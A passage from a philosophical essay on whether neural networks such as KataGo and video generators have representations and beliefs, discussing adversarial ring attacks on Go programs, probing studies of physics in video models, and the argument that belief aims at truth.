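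Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs and rewards, produces goals. But training on correct answers also gives functions to parts of a network. So on this view, both a Go program that learned by playing and the Othello network that learned to predict legal moves could have states that fail to perform those functions.

On a function-based theory, the content of a network's states depends on the network's past. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a strong Go program. The resulting network would play the same moves, but on this theory its states would be about nothing and could never be false. People who find that absurd have a reason to prefer a theory on which content depends only on the network as it is now.

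### How to beat KataGo

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which players call its liberties. KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program that works much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the opponent won 72 per cent of 50 games.

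KataGo's opponent is not good at Go, and a novice on the team beat it. The opponent beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones, then capturing the ring.

In one game the team analysed, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 White began a small group that looked dead, and Black's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74 White slowly surrounded the ring. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved it with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost those stones. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and then the estimate collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

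A single loss doesn't show that a 99 per cent estimate of winning was wrong, since a player with a 99 per cent chance of winning should still lose one game in a hundred. But KataGo lost almost every game against this opponent.

The errors are also too regular to be a breakdown. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The best move and the fate of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, yet the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically. Other programs that humans almost never beat share the weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server.

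### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings, which stopped the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between nearby points, with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The new attackers again captured rings.

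| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

To a human, the new rings were almost the same as the old ones and no harder to deal with. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent" a shape that amateurs learn easily.

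Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that a later design mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the "attack probability" in 24 recorded games from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. Those were old attacks, though, and the earlier defences also held up well until someone trained a new attacker.

A simple explanation for the vulnerability is that large rings are rare in both self-play and human games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both of the networks they compared on human games, and the purely convolutional one was still highly vulnerable.

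### A false belief or a different content?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed a mechanism in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Each stone might pass its neighbours a running count of the group's liberties. Roughly, the message from stone $s$ to stone $t$ would be

$$m_{s \to t} = \ell(s) + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{u \to s}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the number of empty points next to $s$, and $u$ ranges over the other stones of the group that touch $s$. (A correction would deal with empty points that touch several stones.) In a group shaped like a line or a tree, the messages start at the tips and add up to the right total. In a ring there are no tips, so the messages keep circulating and count the same liberties again. If a ring has 6 liberties, a message that has gone round twice reports 12.

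Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening, and estimated that the running count would work in over 99.9 per cent of games. The vision transformer's failure suggests that message passing between neighbours can't be the full explanation, but the point about rare data still holds.

Suppose KataGo has a state that makes it treat a group as safe, and that a doomed ring triggers this state. (Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer that respond differently when a ring is broken, but they didn't edit those channels to see what they do.) If the state means "this group is safe", KataGo has a false belief, or at least a false representation. If it means "the running count is high", the state is true, and KataGo has no view about the ring's safety that could be false.

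A strict informational theory supports reading the state as being about the running count, because the state can occur without safety but not without a high count. Dretske's appeal to a learning period gives the same result if training included even a few doomed rings. A structural theory also tends to support this reading, since the state would match the running count exactly and safety only approximately. But a representation can contain mistakes, so a structural theory needs a further rule for when an inaccurate representation of one thing counts as an accurate representation of another.

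To apply Fodor's theory, we need to know whether the network's response to doomed rings depends on its response to safe groups. KataGo's extra training comes close to testing this. Afterwards, KataGo resisted the original attack and still played ordinary positions well, so its response to safe groups can survive without at least some of its response to rings. This favours the view that the state means "safe". However, if Wu is right, both responses depend on the running count, so Fodor's test might imply that the state is about the count instead.

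Function-based theories give the best case for a false belief. Training kept these weights because they helped KataGo predict results and win. A high running count was useful only because it usually went with real liberties, and so with safety. But proponents of these theories disagree about a similar case in toads. Toads have a visual state that fires at small, dark, moving objects, and it survived because it helped them catch flies. Karen Neander takes it to represent small, dark, moving things, whereas on Millikan's approach it represents food, because the toad needs food to be there when it snaps. For KataGo, Neander's reasoning would favour the running count as what the state represents, and Millikan's would favour safety.

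Millikan's approach seems better. If a state's content were always what the network's algorithm computes, a network in working order could never be wrong. We could not then say what is wrong with KataGo's play when it leaves a group to die that it could save.

The program's estimate of winning raises a separate difficulty, because KataGo's value network learned to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself. On a function-based theory, "99 per cent" might mean that Black would win if KataGo played both sides. That could be true even in a position with a doomed ring, because KataGo playing White might also miss the capture. This is easy to test by having KataGo play both sides from such positions many times. If Black wins about 99 per cent of the games, the estimate is accurate about self-play and misleading only about this opponent. If White usually wins, the estimate is wrong about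 both.

Breaking the ring can't show whether the state means "safe" or "high running count", because a ring would trigger it on either reading. Researchers would need to find the state, switch it on for an ordinary group that is in danger, and see how the rest of the network responds. The state works as "safe" if KataGo stops defending the group whatever the danger is, and as a count of liberties if the change matters only in races where each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first. Researchers would have to test many positions because, according to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a network's overcounting may depend on context. Even then, the later layers would use the number in the same way whether it stood for the true count or the running count, so choosing between those two takes a theory of content as well as an experiment.

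Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 simulations. With 500,000, it preferred a winning move in eight of them, because the search found lines in which the group dies, not because the running count fell. So the search's evaluations do seem to concern the outcome, and it is more plausible that the whole program has a false belief about the game than that the network alone does. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

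### Stones, positions or numbers

So far, "group" could have meant glass stones on a wooden board, a position in an abstract game, or a pattern in the network's input numbers. A well-known objection to language models is relevant to which of these it means. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to a system itself, and not only to the people who read them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't connect its words to the world. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander invents a catapult, the octopus has no idea what the islanders are talking about.

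Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain does connect cats to the model, since cats cause people to write about cats and this text shapes the model's states. They add that a representation doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, even though a drop in air pressure causes both. They also argue that a capable model might infer what produced its text, and cite experiments by Adam Shai and others in which networks given only the outputs of a hidden process developed internal states that tracked the process itself. Finally, they point out that some models now take images as well as text, so the objection would apply at most to text-only systems.

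The reply about hidden processes carries over well to the Othello network, whose states tracked a board that it never saw.

The reply about causal chains can apply to KataGo if the chain leads to positions recorded in software. It works less well if the chain has to lead to glass stones, because a program can learn Go entirely from self-play, without physical stones. Two people who play online are really playing Go, and the position in the server's memory is a real Go position that can have effects, although an abstract game can't. KataGo's training games were real in the same way, and its contact with them was more direct than a language model's contact with cats, because each move it made changed the position, and the new position became its next input.

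The remaining possibility is that a Go network's state is about the input numbers rather than the position. The numbers match the position perfectly, so neither information nor structure can rule this out. But rotating the board changes which numbers go where without changing whether a group is safe, so a state that responds to safe groups in every orientation isn't about any particular inputs. It could still be about a very complicated pattern in them, but the only manageable way to describe that pattern is with the rules of Go, which also explain why training preserved the state.

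Two games can have the same structure, however. In one game, players take turns choosing different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, this game is the same as noughts and crosses. Suppose a network learned from software that stored nine options and a list of the eight winning sets of three. Nothing in the network's structure or training would determine whether its states were about lines or sums. The sensible answer is that they are about what the two games share, such as which choice wins.

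KataGo's states are likewise best understood as about positions in a game defined by its rules, whether the pieces are glass, pixels or entries in memory. They can also be about a particular wooden board if someone enters its position into the program. If KataGo then rates a ring of stones on that board as safe when it cannot be saved, it is wrong about those physical stones too, but only because a person has connected them to its input.

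## What image and video generators represent

People discovered KataGo's blind spot for rings because the program lost games. Video generators don't play against anyone, but researchers can test them by filming an event, giving a generator the beginning, and comparing the ending it produces with what really happened.

### Generated clips against filmed ones

Motamed, Culp and colleagues did this with 396 clips in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, using a test called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 situations twice each from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck placed partway along it, so the dominoes beyond the duck should stay up. They included odd details like the duck because a generator could continue an ordinary row of dominoes correctly just by copying its training clips. Each clip lasts eight seconds. The generator receives either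 a single frame or up to three seconds of the opening, and has to produce the last five seconds. All but one of the generators also received a caption that described the opening without revealing the ending.

The score depends on where things moved, when they moved there, how much movement each place had, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 would mean the generated ending was as close to the filmed one as two takes of the same event are to each other. The best of the eight generators, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips looked the most realistic. When the team asked a language model that accepts video to pick the generated clip from a pair, it was right about Sora's clips only 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

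Sora's score is probably too harsh because Sora often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions not to, and the scoring treats a cut as movement in the wrong places. Even so, when human viewers had to choose the more physically plausible of a real clip and a generated one, they chose the real one in at least 23 of 25 trials for every generator. In one of the stranger failures, a burning match went into water and Runway Gen 3 produced a candle that appeared from nowhere and lit. The generators also got some scenes right, such as VideoPoet's paint smearing across glass.

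These generators date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the general problem seems to have lasted. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of newer tests and finds that generated clips still tend to look plausible but fail under closer inspection.

A generator could also get many clips right without having learned anything general. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bingyi Kang and colleagues on simple simulated mechanics, in which larger generators still failed to extrapolate beyond their training clips and instead imitated the nearest training case. Suppose every ball in the training clips moves at between 1 and 4 metres a second, and a new clip starts with a ball moving at 6. A generator that had learned that balls keep their speed would keep it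 at 6, while one that copied the nearest case would slow it to 4.

Motamed and colleagues interpret the same work more hopefully, as a sign that video models could learn physical laws with enough data. Both views could be right if "enough" means data that covers nearly every case. But then it would be odd to say that the generator believes the law, because it would be more like someone who has memorised the answers to many sums.

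### Pixels or objects

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, argues that Sora is at best a fairly good guide to how the world looks, not how it works. A physics engine, the software that moves things around in a video game, keeps a list of objects and their locations, updates the list, and then draws a view of it. An object that goes behind a wall stays on the list. Marcus thinks Sora has only pixels and no objects, and that this is why people and animals in its clips vanish and reappear, chairs float, and ants have four legs. When good physics conflicts with a smooth sequence of images, Sora produces the smooth sequence.

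If Marcus is right, none of a generator's states is about a ball, so it can't have beliefs about balls. But bad clips are weak evidence that he is right, because a network's output can be wrong even when an earlier state is right. Leela's policy network identified winning moves in its middle layers and then output other moves.

Representing objects also may not require anything like a physics engine. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a long debate among psychologists about whether people have one in their heads or rely on a collection of rules and shortcuts. People believe that dropped balls fall whichever account is right, so the lack of a physics engine shouldn't settle whether a generator believes it either.

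Some evidence on the other side comes from "zero-shot" tasks, which the generators were not trained to do. Esmati and colleagues cite *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, by Thaddäus Wiedemer and others (2025), as a sign that large generators have begun to show compositional reasoning and some understanding of how things interact. Copying one training clip doesn't easily explain success at an unfamiliar task, although a generator might still be combining pieces of many clips. Researchers have to examine a generator's internal states to find out whether any of them are about objects.

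### Running a generator backwards

Researchers began with still pictures. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) reports that Chen and others showed in 2023 that linear probes can read the geometry of a scene, such as its depth, from inside an image generator. Because a picture is flat, an internal state that tracks how far away things are captures more than the colours of the pixels.

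With video, there is an obstacle. To test whether a generator's states distinguish possible events from impossible ones, researchers need clips that they already know to be one or the other. But a generator normally starts from noise and produces a clip of its own. Esmati and colleagues got round this by running the process backwards. Their generators don't estimate the noise directly. They estimate a closely related quantity, the velocity $v$, which is the direction and rate at which a noisy clip should change to become a clean one. The team compressed an existing clip, in the way the generator requires, and then repeatedly took a small step against the velocity:

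$$z_k = z_{k+1} - \Delta \, v(z_{k+1}, t_{k+1})$$

Here $z_{k+1}$ is the cleaner version of the clip, $z_k$ the slightly noisier one, $\Delta$ the size of the step, and $t_{k+1}$ the stage of the process. The formula is approximate because an exact reversal would need the velocity at $z_k$, which isn't known yet. But when the team ran the generator forwards from the resulting noise, they got the original clip back with only minor flaws. They could therefore record roughly the activity the generator would have had if it had made the clip itself.

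The clips came from two collections, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible events with impossible ones. In an impossible clip, an object might disappear behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or pass through something solid. The team trained linear probes to classify single clips as possible or impossible from the activity of three generators. The probes were most accurate on Wan, at 81.27 per cent. The same kind of probe reached 71.36 per cent on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learned by predicting numerical summaries of hidden parts of clips. On the compressed clips, before a generator had processed them, the probes were 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance.

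The gap between Wan and V-JEPA 2 may be smaller than it looks, because both figures are averages over all the layers of a network, which understate the accuracy of the best layers. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's early layers are close to chance on IntPhys, and that accuracy jumps to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. On IntPhys2, a harder collection with realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that all the networks scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, with no clear lead for the generators.

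It's also uncertain what the probes detected. Impossible events are unusual, and very few training clips can have shown a ball vanishing behind a screen. The probes might therefore have detected a state that meant "unlike the training clips" rather than "impossible", much as KataGo's state might mean "high running count" rather than "safe". Clips of strange but possible events, such as dominoes stopped by a duck, could help distinguish the two. If a probe trained on IntPhys classified those clips as impossible, it would probably be detecting strangeness.

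The team also tried going backwards from clip to noise in 20 large steps instead of 100 small ones. The recovered noise still gave back a faithful clip, but the probe's accuracy on Wan fell from 82 to 57 per cent. They conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to clip. Another possibility is that large steps put the network into states it would never reach in ordinary use, where a probe trained on only a few hundred clips can't detect much.

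### Speed, momentum and gravity

A network might distinguish possible from impossible events without representing anything about how objects move. Kneifl and colleagues looked for representations of speed, momentum and gravity. They used a physics simulator to make 200 clips each of a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air, so they knew the exact values in every clip. They added noise to each clip, passed it once through a generator, and trained linear probes on the generator's activity.

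As a baseline, they also trained probes on the generator's input, the noisy clip and a clean first frame. The scores below are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation between clips that a probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Baseline scores are in brackets, and all scores are for a moderate amount of noise.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
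|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

Gravity doesn't show in any single frame, and a simple probe found little trace of it even in the compressed clip without noise. The generators must have combined information from different moments to represent it.

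To keep the ball from landing, the team set gravity in these clips between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared, about a fiftieth of the Earth's, and varied it from clip to clip. A probe that recovers the right value is therefore detecting how fast things fall in that clip. That might be part of a judgement about the clip, but it isn't a general belief that unsupported things fall, which would have to be stored in the weights. Kneifl and colleagues make the related point that their probes detect physical states and don't test whether the law connecting those states holds.

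The results also bear on Marcus's claim that there are no objects in a generator. The networks divide a clip into small patches of space and time and keep separate activations for each. Probes on the patches around the ball, only 1 to 2 per cent of the total, did better than probes on the average of all patches. Probes on patches that followed a mirror image of the ball's path did much worse. Even the activations for patches from a single moment contained information about speed and gravity, so the networks had gathered it from across the clip and stored it in the activations for the patches around the ball.

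This looks much like keeping a record for each object. However, the ball's patches also contain its pixels, and nothing hid the ball in these clips. A better test would send the ball behind a screen and look for its speed in the patches that show only the screen. If those patches still encoded the speed, and changing the encoded speed changed when the ball came out, it would be hard to argue that the generator represents only pixels.

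Before a collision, the patches around a ball also contained information about its speed afterwards. Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation, but the network received the whole clip at once, including a noisy version of the frames after the collision. It may have been passing information back from those frames instead of predicting the ball's speed.

A probe trained on scenes of a rolling ball could usually also read the speed of a rolling drinks can, or of a ball on a different floor, once the team had used ten new clips to correct its scale. The median score in new scenes was about 0.9 for Wan and CogVideoX but only about 0.3 for Open-Sora, even though Open-Sora's scores in familiar scenes had been good.

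### Reversing a rolling ball

The evidence so far concerns what information a generator contains. To find out whether a generator uses any of it, Kneifl and colleagues started from 52 samples of noise that had each led to a clip of a ball rolling left. They generated the clips again, pushing the activity in one layer towards the pattern that their probe classified as "rolling right" during the first quarter of the process. For comparison, they also ran one test in which they pushed the activity towards "rolling left", and another in which they left it alone and asked for a ball rolling right in the prompt.

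| Share of balls that rolled right instead | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a push towards "right" | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| After a prompt asking for "right" | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| After a push towards "left" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit reversed fewer than half of the balls, but it worked better than asking. It also damaged the clips. After the push towards "left", which should have changed nothing, the tracking software found a ball rolling left in only 77 per cent of Wan's clips and 33 per cent of Open-Sora's. But no balls rolled right after that push, so damage alone doesn't explain the reversals. A state that carries the ball's direction seems to help determine where the ball goes, which is the kind of evidence the use condition requires.

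There is no such evidence for the other quantities. Kneifl and colleagues had good probes for gravity and speed only when they averaged the activity over many patches. When they added an averaged pattern back into the network, small additions had no effect and large ones ruined the clip before the motion changed. A more precise edit might succeed, since a ball occupies so few patches. For now, the only evidence that generators represent gravity is that their activity contains information about it.

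### Surprise in video encoders

Encoders such as V-JEPA 2 don't generate video, but researchers can test them without a probe by treating the size of their prediction errors as a measure of surprise, much as Wynn's experiment with infants and toys used looking time. Ghorbani reports that Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested networks on collections including IntPhys and found signs of surprise at impossible events in those that predict numerical summaries. Networks that predict pixels stayed closer to chance.

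An advantage of this method is that nobody teaches the network, or a probe, which clips are impossible, so any difference in the errors comes from what the network learned to expect. But researchers calculate the error and call it surprise. As with AlphaZero, this doesn't show that the network registers its own mistake.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of video encoders, V-JEPA and VideoMAE, with one generator, LTX-Video, and the generator did worse. The VideoMAE encoders had learned by filling in missing pixels. The comparison used two collections of clips, IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs. Each IntPhys2 scene has two possible clips and two impossible ones, and a scene counted as correct only if a probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones. A random ranking would do this one time in six.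 In Minimal Video Pairs, the two clips in a pair look almost the same but only one is possible, and the probe had to be right about both.

The team used several kinds of probe. The linear probes received a network's activity averaged over the whole clip. The "attentive" probes received the activity for each patch separately and could compare patches. These are the percentages correct for the best layer of each network.

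| Network | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

With attentive probes, LTX-Video comes last on both collections, V-JEPA is best on the pairs, and VideoMAE is best on IntPhys2. But with linear probes, LTX-Video is about level with the best encoder on IntPhys2 and ahead of every encoder on the pairs. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes on averaged activity, so the two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. The data also overlap, since more than half of the pairs came from InfLevel, one of the collections that Esmati and colleagues used.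 Punzo and colleagues didn't test Wan, and they recorded the generator at a range of noise levels instead of running it backwards, but the choice of probe probably explains most of the disagreement.

On the pairs, V-JEPA's score rises from 47.5 to 95.0 per cent when the probe can compare different moments, so the attentive probe may itself be doing much of the computation that separates possible from impossible events. For example, it could detect a ball in the early patches and none in the later ones, and learn from the labels that this combination counts as impossible. The network would then represent a ball at one time and no ball at another, but the probe, rather than the network, would classify the change as impossible.

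Punzo and colleagues checked that the probe's accuracy didn't come from the probe alone. Performance collapsed when they trained attentive probes on randomly shuffled labels. When they shuffled the frames of each clip, LTX-Video's score on the pairs fell by 49 percentage points, so the probe relied on information about the order of events. On IntPhys2, however, shuffling the frames made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's score, which suggests that the probe used a cue that doesn't depend on order.

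Joseph and colleagues examined how encoders organise this information. They could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, at about the point where possible and impossible clips became distinguishable. Yet the parts of the activity that carried direction overlapped with those that carried plausibility no more than randomly chosen parts would. A physics engine would use the same record of an object's motion for every purpose, so the researchers conclude that the encoders don't work like one.

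The lack of overlap is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the encoder could use a ball's direction to work out that a clip is impossible and then store the result somewhere else. Joseph and colleagues found that representing direction and detecting impossible clips depend on the same machinery. When they stopped some attention heads from comparing nearby moments, the network's accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent, while its ability to classify still photographs fell only slightly.

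### Whether a generator knows what it fails to draw

Esmati and colleagues sum up their findings by saying that video generators know more than they show. A generator might have states that distinguish a falling ball from a floating one and still produce a clip in which the ball floats. If so, bad clips would not be evidence that the generator lacks beliefs about falling.

Part of this is clearly possible, but they probed the generators' activity on clips from IntPhys and InfLevel, whereas the failures they cite are in clips that generators made from scratch. People can often spot a badly drawn hand without being able to draw a good one, and a generator might likewise respond differently to an impossible clip but still be unable to avoid making one. Such a gap between two abilities wouldn't show that the generator had the right information about the clip it was getting wrong.

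Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge during generation itself and mostly failed to find it. The study used MDM and MotionDiffuse, diffusion models that turn a prompt such as "a person jumps forward" into the changing positions of a person's joints. Researchers can use those positions to calculate exactly whether the person is balanced, off the ground, or falling at the right rate. They can also inspect the network's current estimate of the finished movement at every step of removing noise.

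Ghorbani found no sign that one version of MDM, a fifth of the way through generating a movement, held knowledge of the finished movement's balance beyond what was in its current estimate. Flexible probes, tuned equally carefully for both, predicted the balance with an $R^2$ of 0.89 from the estimate and 0.86 from the best layer. Adding the layer to the estimate did not improve the prediction. An earlier comparison, which used less data, seemed to show hidden knowledge because it used a good way of reading the layer and worse ways of reading the estimate. A linear probe on the layer gave 0.84, while calculating the balance directly from the estimate gave 0.78 and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.72.

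There is a general reason to be suspicious of such gaps. As with the board-game networks, processing can make information easier to extract but can't add any. If $y$ is some fact about the finished movement, $\hat{x}$ the network's current estimate, $a$ the activity of one of its layers, $x$ the noisy input and $u$ the prompt, then in MDM

$$I(y; \hat{x}) \le I(y; a, x) \le I(y; x, u)$$

This holds because the network computes the estimate from the activity and the input, and computes the activity from the input and the prompt.

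The same reasoning applies to the compressed clips from which Esmati and colleagues could read nothing. The clips must have contained the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Ghorbani took Wan's compressed versions of the IntPhys clips and added one fixed calculation, the size of the change from each frame to the next in different parts of the picture. A linear probe could then pick out the impossible clip in 80 per cent of pairs, although it classified only 62 per cent of single clips correctly. That is well short of what Esmati and colleagues found inside Wan, so the generator seems to do useful processing. But Ghorbani's result also means that some of the impossible clips can be identified by how much the picture changes, which a network could register without representing any objects.

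Ghorbani found one case of a network knowing more than it showed, at least in this thin sense of "knowing". A fifth of the way through the process, MDM's layers contained information about how fast a jumping person would fall that no probe could get from the estimate. Adding a layer raised the $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43. The gain had mostly gone by the time the process was 60 per cent complete, because probes could by then get the information from the estimate itself. The layers therefore seem to have held an intermediate result that later reached the estimate, rather than information that never would. Video generators might be different, and the same comparison would be worth making with their estimates, which are much harder to read than a list of joint positions.

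Information that a probe can easily read from a generator may not drive its output. Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time, let the generator finish the clip, and used their probes to score how implausible the result was. In Wan, the probes read plausibility best at around layer 22 of 30, but noise in layers 3 to 5 made the clips most implausible. In LTX-Video, the probes did best in the middle layers, but noise in the early and late layers had a larger effect.

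The result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layers do the important computation. It doesn't show that the readable layers do nothing. Damage to the early layers has more chance to spread because everything later in the network depends on them, and the harm was measured with the same kind of probe whose meaning is in question. As with the Othello network, an edit with a specific, predicted effect is better evidence. Kneifl and colleagues' reversal of the ball is an edit of this kind.

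To show convincingly that a generator knows what it fails to draw, researchers would have to find a clip that was going wrong, such as one in which a dropped ball hangs in the air, and show that a state inside the generator still represented the ball as falling. They would then have to strengthen that state and see the ball fall. The closest result so far is in chess, where reducing the influence of the opponent's threats led Leela to play most of the winning moves it had found and then abandoned.

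An error can also come from limits on what a network can draw, even when nothing is wrong with what it represents. When the prompt asks for a person walking on a balance beam, MDM nearly always produces someone walking in mid-air. Ghorbani's measure counts this as a physical error because the body is off the ground and doesn't fall. But MDM can output only a person's joints, so it can't show the beam, and a person on a beam would be walking above the floor.

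## Truth as the standard a belief must meet

A clip in which a dropped ball hangs in the air is wrong if the task is to show what would really happen, but not if the prompt asked for a magic trick. The generator's states might have the same content in both cases, that the ball is staying up. So a state with false content isn't always defective, whereas under the fifth condition every false belief is.

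### The aim of belief

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the slogan that belief aims at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Williams meant that people assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is believing it to be true, and that saying "I believe it's raining" is usually a qualified way of claiming that it's raining. Later philosophers have used the slogan to describe a single feature that is supposed to distinguish belief from every other attitude.

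"Believing it to be true" can't be that feature, since someone who hopes that the corner group will live also hopes that this will be true. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) say that people treat what they desire or hope for as something to be made true, and what they believe as already true. But people also treat what they suppose or imagine as already true. Shah and Velleman don't think that belief has a special role in producing behaviour either. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a course handout on an earlier essay by Velleman, describes a child who pretends to be an elephant and reaches with an imaginary trunk towards a chair that stands for a pail of water. On Velleman's view, imagining moves the child in much the way that a belief would.

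Shah and Velleman distinguish belief from other attitudes by how people form it and how they judge it. Someone adopts an assumption because it's useful in an argument and drops it when it stops being useful, whereas a belief responds to evidence and is correct if and only if it is true. In Velleman's earlier account, a believer doesn't have to try consciously to accept only truths. It is enough that natural selection, education or training has designed some part of the believer to do so. If conscious effort were required, a network with no intentions about what to accept could not have beliefs.

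But a state can respond to the truth without being a belief. In one of the handout's counterexamples, a history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student imagines a cavalry charge only if there was one, yet imagining the charge isn't believing that it happened. A defender of Velleman could reply that the student is only forming mental pictures, without regarding anything as true.

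Guesses are another hard case, because a false guess fails as a guess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Owens objects that someone making a guess can weigh truth against other goals, such as winning a bigger prize for one of the answers. Belief doesn't allow this. A large reward for believing that it's sunny may give someone a reason to try to believe it, but it doesn't help them work out whether it is sunny.

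Shah and Velleman explain this by making the standard of truth part of the concept of belief. When a president announces that another country is hiding weapons, a listener may wonder, "Should I believe that?" The listener can answer only by considering whether the country is hiding weapons. Knowing the answer to that question doesn't settle whether to imagine that the country is hiding them. This explanation covers only people who are deliberating about what to believe. Shah and Velleman accept that many beliefs form without deliberation, which is how wishful thinking can influence them. So a network that never asks itself what to believe could still have beliefs on their account.

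### The argument from training

Hofweber and colleagues use the standard of truth to argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Their argument seems to apply to any network trained only to model data:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state with some other standard isn't a belief.
2. A state's standard of correctness depends on what the state is supposed to achieve.
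3. A network trained only to model data is supposed to do just that, and its internal states are supposed to help it do so.
4. A state in such a network is therefore defective if it makes the network model the data worse, but not simply because it is false.
5. So none of the network's states are beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the states represent the world, that a network might build a world model, and that the model might be accurate. But they argue that an inaccurate model would be just as good if it helped the network learn the data. Suppose a video generator learns from action films, in which cars that go over cliffs nearly always explode. A state that represents falling cars as exploding is false of real cars, but it does what it is supposed to do, because it helps the generator model those films better than a more accurate state would.

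They allow three kinds of exception. If people rate a model's answers and training rewards truthful ones, the model's states can acquire the further purpose of being true. A model with a camera may also qualify if its states respond to what the camera shows and perception has the function of being accurate. A model trained on text may qualify too if its designers selected the text for being true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

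They have doubts about two of these exceptions. Human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false, and a camera shows a model only how things appear. They add that people have the same problem with their senses.

The step from 3 to 4 also fails for states that are about the data. If a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the next word, it models the data well only if "Paris" comes next in about 80 per cent of such cases. For that state, modelling the data well is the same as being accurate. So even if the argument shows that the model has no beliefs about France, the model could still have beliefs about text. How far the argument applies to each network therefore depends on what its training data are about.

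### What AlphaZero's evaluation could be right about

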